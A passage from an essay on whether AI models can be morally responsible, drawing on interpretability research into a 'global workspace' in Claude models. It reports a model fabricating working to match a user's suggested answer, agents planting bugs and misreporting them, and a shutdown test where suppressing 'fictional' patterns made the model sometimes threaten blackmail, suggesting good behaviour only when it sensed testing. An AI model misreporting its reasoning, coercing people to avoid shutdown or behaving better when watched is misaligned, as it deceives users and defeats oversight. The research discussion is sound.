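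This mistake may not matter much for agency. People can't report how their brains retrieve the sum of 6 and 9 either, and that process isn't their reason for answering 15.

In a second, more worrying example, the user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, a figure it had reached by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the working changed to fit. When the problem instead involved the square root of 64, which the model could work out, it gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

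Davidson held that people act for a reason only if that reason causes what they do. The model derived the cosine in its written working from the user's answer, so on this view the cosine was not its reason for giving that answer. But a student who copies an answer from the back of the book and invents her working also acts for a reason, though not the one she writes down. So the example shows that the model's explanation was poor evidence of why it gave the answer, but not that it had no reason.

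People often misreport their reasons without meaning to deceive. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) compare the addition example with "choice blindness", in which people tricked about what they chose may justify a choice they never made. A standard that required a model's explanations to always be accurate would exclude people too.

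Written reasoning can also contribute to a model's answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed patterns involved in Sonnet 4.5's silent reasoning, its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. They think the model was using the written steps to store information it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

Some of a model's reports about itself are accurate as well. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered, and when they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby. So its answer depended on the internal state it was supposed to describe. Perhaps a model can report what it is currently representing better than how it reached a conclusion.

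If the nurse asks the rota agent why it called her lazy, its explanation may be plausible but have little to do with the cause. The hospital could learn more from an experiment, such as removing a note about a missed shift from her file, if it contains one, and running the agent again to see whether it still calls her lazy.

### Whether moral considerations make a difference

Fischer and Ravizza hold that a responsible agent must be receptive to moral reasons, so it matters whether anything inside a model represents moral considerations and affects what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence on this question from an experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5.

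1. They took partly finished tasks and interrupted them with a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be.
2. They trained the model to answer with a reflection based on ethical principles written by Anthropic. They did not train it on how to carry out the tasks themselves.
3. They tested it on new tasks without asking it to reflect.

In one test, the model read 27 long records in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one by editing the code. It then had to write a progress report. Another language model scored each report from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for explicitly presenting it as real. The reflection training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07.

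Training made patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more active before the model wrote anything. Suppressing 176 patterns related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25, so these patterns seem to account for most of the improvement. In a second test, where the model had hidden instructions to deceive users, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Suppressing 63 patterns raised it only to 0.23, so part of that improvement must have come from something else.

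This is better evidence of receptivity than a model's ability to write about honesty, because the moral concepts influenced its conduct when nobody asked about morals. But suppressing many of them at once doesn't show how the model weighs particular reasons. It might not treat a planted bug in a hospital's software as any worse than one in a game. The suppression also doesn't show that the model cared about honesty for its own sake, since it could have used moral concepts for some other end, just as a donor who gives to Oxfam to cut her tax bill has to recognise which organisations are charities.

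Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a second experiment, in which Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The model never tried to blackmail him. But patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails, and when researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic suggests that the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

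Suppressing the patterns may also have disrupted other things, so the result is not conclusive. But if Anthropic is right, the model resembles Nora, the volunteer who would have left the £40 in the till if a police officer had been at the counter. She would have been reacting to a reason, but not to the fact that the money belonged to someone else. That kind of reaction satisfies Fischer and Ravizza's reactivity condition, so a model could meet the condition and still behave worse whenever it took a situation to be real.

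A fuller test of reasons-responsiveness would vary the wording and the facts separately. First, the experimenter would reword a moral problem without changing any relevant fact, and the answer should stay the same. Then the experimenter would change one relevant fact and keep the wording as close as possible, and the answer should change if the new fact is important enough. Many people give different answers about a medical programme depending on whether they read how many patients it would save or how many would die. It would therefore be fairer to compare a model with people who answer the same questions than to disqualify it for any sensitivity to wording. Even a perfect score would be evidence only about outputs, which Block's look-up table could reproduce.

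### A shared workspace

Levy thinks people are responsible for an act only if they are aware of what makes it good or bad, and he explains awareness with global workspace theory. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something like that workspace in language models. They reasoned that people can usually put conscious information into words, so they searched for internal patterns that dispose a model to say particular words, whether or not it says them.

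Their method measures how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, at the same point in the text or later:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ,

where hₗ is the list of numbers at layer l and h_final is the list at the last layer. They average over a thousand samples of text, so that effects peculiar to one context largely cancel out. Combining J with the model's usual way of scoring words gives one pattern for each word-piece in its vocabulary. They call the part of the model's activity that a few of these patterns can make up the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for such a table of effects.

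About 25 of the patterns are typically active at once. They account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but they strongly affect its reasoning. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5, which used 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step.

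In a workspace, many processes should be able to use the same information. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across a wider range of subjects, though, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The swaps worked best with countries and had little success with number words.

The model can also use information without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. They compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they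 say they cannot see.

When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each point in the text, across enough layers, accuracy fell to near zero on questions that required an intermediate step that was not written out, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and find answers in a passage. This is further evidence that the organisation of processing matters more than its amount, because the suppressed patterns made up a small part of the model's activity and the rest could not replace them.

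Researchers could also use the workspace to apply Levy's condition to the rota agent. If a pattern for "unkind" had been active while the agent wrote the email, and could have affected whether the agent sent it, the agent would have come closer to meeting the condition. If the agent had written "lazy" only because the word continued the text fluently, it would have been more like Parks following an action script in his sleep. But failing to find the pattern would not prove that the agent was like Parks, because the method identifies only concepts with single-word names and some of its readings make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the workspace.

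Evidence that a model owns its aims is harder to find. The workspace is already present when a model has learned only to predict text, before developers train it to act as an assistant. In one example, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medicine, apparently unaware of the danger. Before the assistant training, patterns for "warning" and "dangerous" became active only once the model began to reply, but afterwards they became active while it was still reading the message. So training can give a model something like a consistent point of view. Such a point of view may be part of what makes an aim the agent's own, but it falls short of Keshet's requirement that an agent make commitments and regard its actions as its own. Dehaene and Naccache also note that the model lacks an enduring memory of past episodes.

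Anthropic's researchers did this work on the company's own models, so outside checks are important. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

What the workspace implies about experience depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it involves phenomenal consciousness, and Anthropic says the experiments do not show that Claude can feel anything. Dehaene and Naccache, by contrast, hold that being conscious of something simply means that it has entered the workspace. They regard the finding as a landmark but urge caution, because the model has no body and largely lacks the sustained loops of activity that keep information in the brain's workspace.

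Some J-space patterns in Claude models seem to help produce language about experience in general, whoever is supposed to be having it. When researchers suppressed part of the J-space, the models' descriptions of their own stream of consciousness became flatter and more mechanical, but so did their descriptions of someone else, such as a person waiting by the phone for news they dreaded. The effect is therefore not clear evidence that the models feel anything. Finding a workspace in a model also can't settle Véliz's question of whether a being that has never felt pleasure or pain could understand why hurting someone matters. If zombies are possible, an exact copy of a person could have a workspace and still feel nothing.
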